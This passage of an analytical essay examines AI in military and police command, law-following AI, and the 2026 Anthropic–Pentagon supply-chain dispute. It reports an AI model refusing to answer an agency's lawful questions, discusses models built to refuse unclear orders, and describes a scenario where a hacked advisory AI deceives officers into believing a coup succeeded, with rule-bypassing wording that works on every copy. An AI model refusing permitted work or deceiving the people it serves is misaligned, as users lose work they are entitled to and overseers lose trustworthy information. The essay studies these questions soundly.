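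Software can also discourage refusal by misleading officers about what their colleagues will do. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most military staff rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A small group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Nobody resists, because each officer believes he would be alone. The plotters can do this without robots because most of the army trusts the same system. Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent developers, partly so that one compromised system cannot control or mislead everybody.

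### Machines that don't panic

One objection to the argument is that the officers it relies on are often frightened, tired or angry. In the hypothetical raid on the wrong flat, a robot could have waited to see what the nurse was holding, because a shot would only have damaged a replaceable machine. Nor would it take revenge for a dead colleague or demand a bribe at a checkpoint as officials in Myanmar reportedly do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for similar reasons that robots could behave more lawfully in war than soldiers do.

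A machine that feels no fear could avoid mistaken shootings, such as when a frightened officer fires in a dark hall. That would matter a great deal for ordinary policing, because these shootings are far more common than coups. But replacing officers would also remove their reluctance to kill, which can stop them from firing on a march when ordered to. A machine would carry out that order unless somebody had built in a limit.

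A country could try to get both benefits by separating the tasks. Forethought tentatively suggests a firm rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers alone would have to deal with an armed uprising. Soldiers could then still refuse orders in the cases where refusal has mattered most. But the rule would also give up the robot's calm in the hall, at least if the robot were armed, and a government losing to an uprising would be tempted to drop it.

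Another option is to keep more people in command. Forethought proposes that each junior officer control only a small group of machines, so that a general would need many subordinates to use a large number of them. Alternatively, a large group could act only after several people had approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. This restores some of the 20 commanders in the hypothetical plan. It also makes the force slower, and an army that fears losing a war to faster machines will be under pressure to remove those people again.

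### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Machines will obey whoever controls them only if their makers build them that way. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey the law and refuse users' orders to break it. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would loyally follow a user's orders, legal or not. They think the requirement is especially important for agents that do the government's work. Forethought likewise recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to take part in coups.

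A machine built to refuse unlawful orders could be better at refusing than a person. It has no career or family to protect, and it can draw on more law than a nineteen-year-old private knows. Every copy would also refuse, so a ruler could not do what the Chinese leadership did in 1989 and look for a more willing general.

This uniformity is also a weakness, because wording that gets one copy to comply will probably work on all of them. Forethought notes that today's models are hard to secure against deliberate attempts to bypass their rules. A ruler who controls the training can also have the models trained not to refuse, whereas he can't remove the consciences of his soldiers.

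The machine would also need to have enough information to recognise an unlawful order. A robot sent to arrest one organiser for tax fraud would receive an order that looks lawful, just as the human team would. But the dispatch system handles all 300 names, so a version designed to follow the law could detect that everyone on the list belongs to the opposition and stop. Apart from the president's circle, it could be the only part of the operation with enough information to refuse. It would do so only if a developer had built in that check and the government had not asked for a version without it.

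Requiring machines to obey the law doesn't protect people where the law itself is repressive. A machine that followed Iran's headscarf laws would enforce them against every violation its cameras detected, whereas human officers get tired or look away. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let them use these powers fully, perhaps only against their opponents.

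### Who decides what is illegal

Even a machine that always obeys the law has to follow somebody's reading of it. In Los Angeles, the Defense Department and a district judge disagreed about whether troops could lawfully control crowds and traffic. If the troops had been law-following robots, their designers would have determined whether they closed a street by programming them to follow the department's lawyers, the most recent court order, or the robots' own reading of the Posse Comitatus Act.

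Forethought examines three ways to handle unclear cases and finds a danger in each.

| How the machine settles an unclear case | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| It infers what the author of the rule intended | The author gains power through intentions that nobody else can find in the text |
| It predicts how a court or committee would rule | The committee could use its rulings to take power |
| It makes its own reasonable reading of the text | Somebody finds a loophole, or the reading is one that few people would accept |

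The danger in relying on a committee shows how much the present system depends on people's willingness to disobey. If a supreme court announced without any basis that it would now govern the country, soldiers would probably ignore it, but a machine trained to accept whatever the court said would obey. Forethought considers training machines to predict what a committee would decide if its members were acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined.

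Its firmest recommendation is to test machines against a huge number of strange and disputed cases before deploying them. That would catch many errors, though the testers would still need to agree on the right answers.

However, a machine that refuses whenever the law is unclear could refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle. A democratic government may reasonably object to this, especially if a private company decided what the machine refuses.

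### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American military has been in a dispute over this question since early 2026 with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion. These limits concern how a government finds people and whether a person still carries out the attack.

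In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

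The declaration went further than ending a contract because it could also stop other companies from using Claude in their military work. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

#### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the Pentagon cited as evidence. In one, researchers at an agency put questions to Claude and got no answers because the model refused. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible Pentagon operation would break the company's terms. Herbert Smith Freehills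 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later fixed the refusal problem.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in November that Anthropic would not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. If his description is accurate, the company's restrictions went well beyond the two that the court's opinion describes, which cover surveillance and autonomous weapons.

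Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the supply chain law for saboteurs, not for a company that disagrees about contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warns in its petition of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond, and that he was punishing the company for its public statements on AI safety.

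Seventeen former national security officials support it. They told the court that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before formally making it, and that the reasons came afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the American war with Iran after its talks with the company had collapsed, which complicates its case that the models were an urgent danger. The judges who sided with the Pentagon were not persuaded by this point because they considered the continued work limited. The military's use of the models also suggests that the two prohibitions left many military uses open.

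#### Two laws and two results

The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
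| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the refused contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation remains in force |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to about what the laws mean. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California decision rather than rejecting it, because the second law is worded more broadly. The courts did disagree on the facts, since one found that Hegseth had punished the company for speaking and the other found no connection.

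The D.C. Circuit also accepted that the department had not followed the required procedure beforehand, but treated the failure as harmless. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the second law, like the first, requires malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is more cautious because such petitions usually fail, but thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve the odds.

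#### Whether a supplier can set limits

Forethought lists terms of service among the safeguards that a government cannot remove on its own. Hegseth could not rewrite Anthropic's contract, but he could exclude the company and look for a supplier that would accept his terms. A limit set by one company lasts only as long as its competitors insist on something similar, or its product is so much better that the military would rather accept the limit. The former officials fear that other developers will now avoid any safeguard the department might dislike.

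The ruling could also affect machines designed to refuse illegal orders. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges still found a risk, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and that training could constrain military operations. A machine that refused illegal orders would also do so because of its training.

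The Pentagon could reply that it asked only for lawful uses and has no objection to a model that refuses to commit crimes. But a model might refuse something the Pentagon considers lawful, and under the September ruling the Pentagon may be able to treat the supplier's stricter reading of the law as a security risk. Congress could reduce the problem by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and a company would no longer have to defend them as terms of its own contract.
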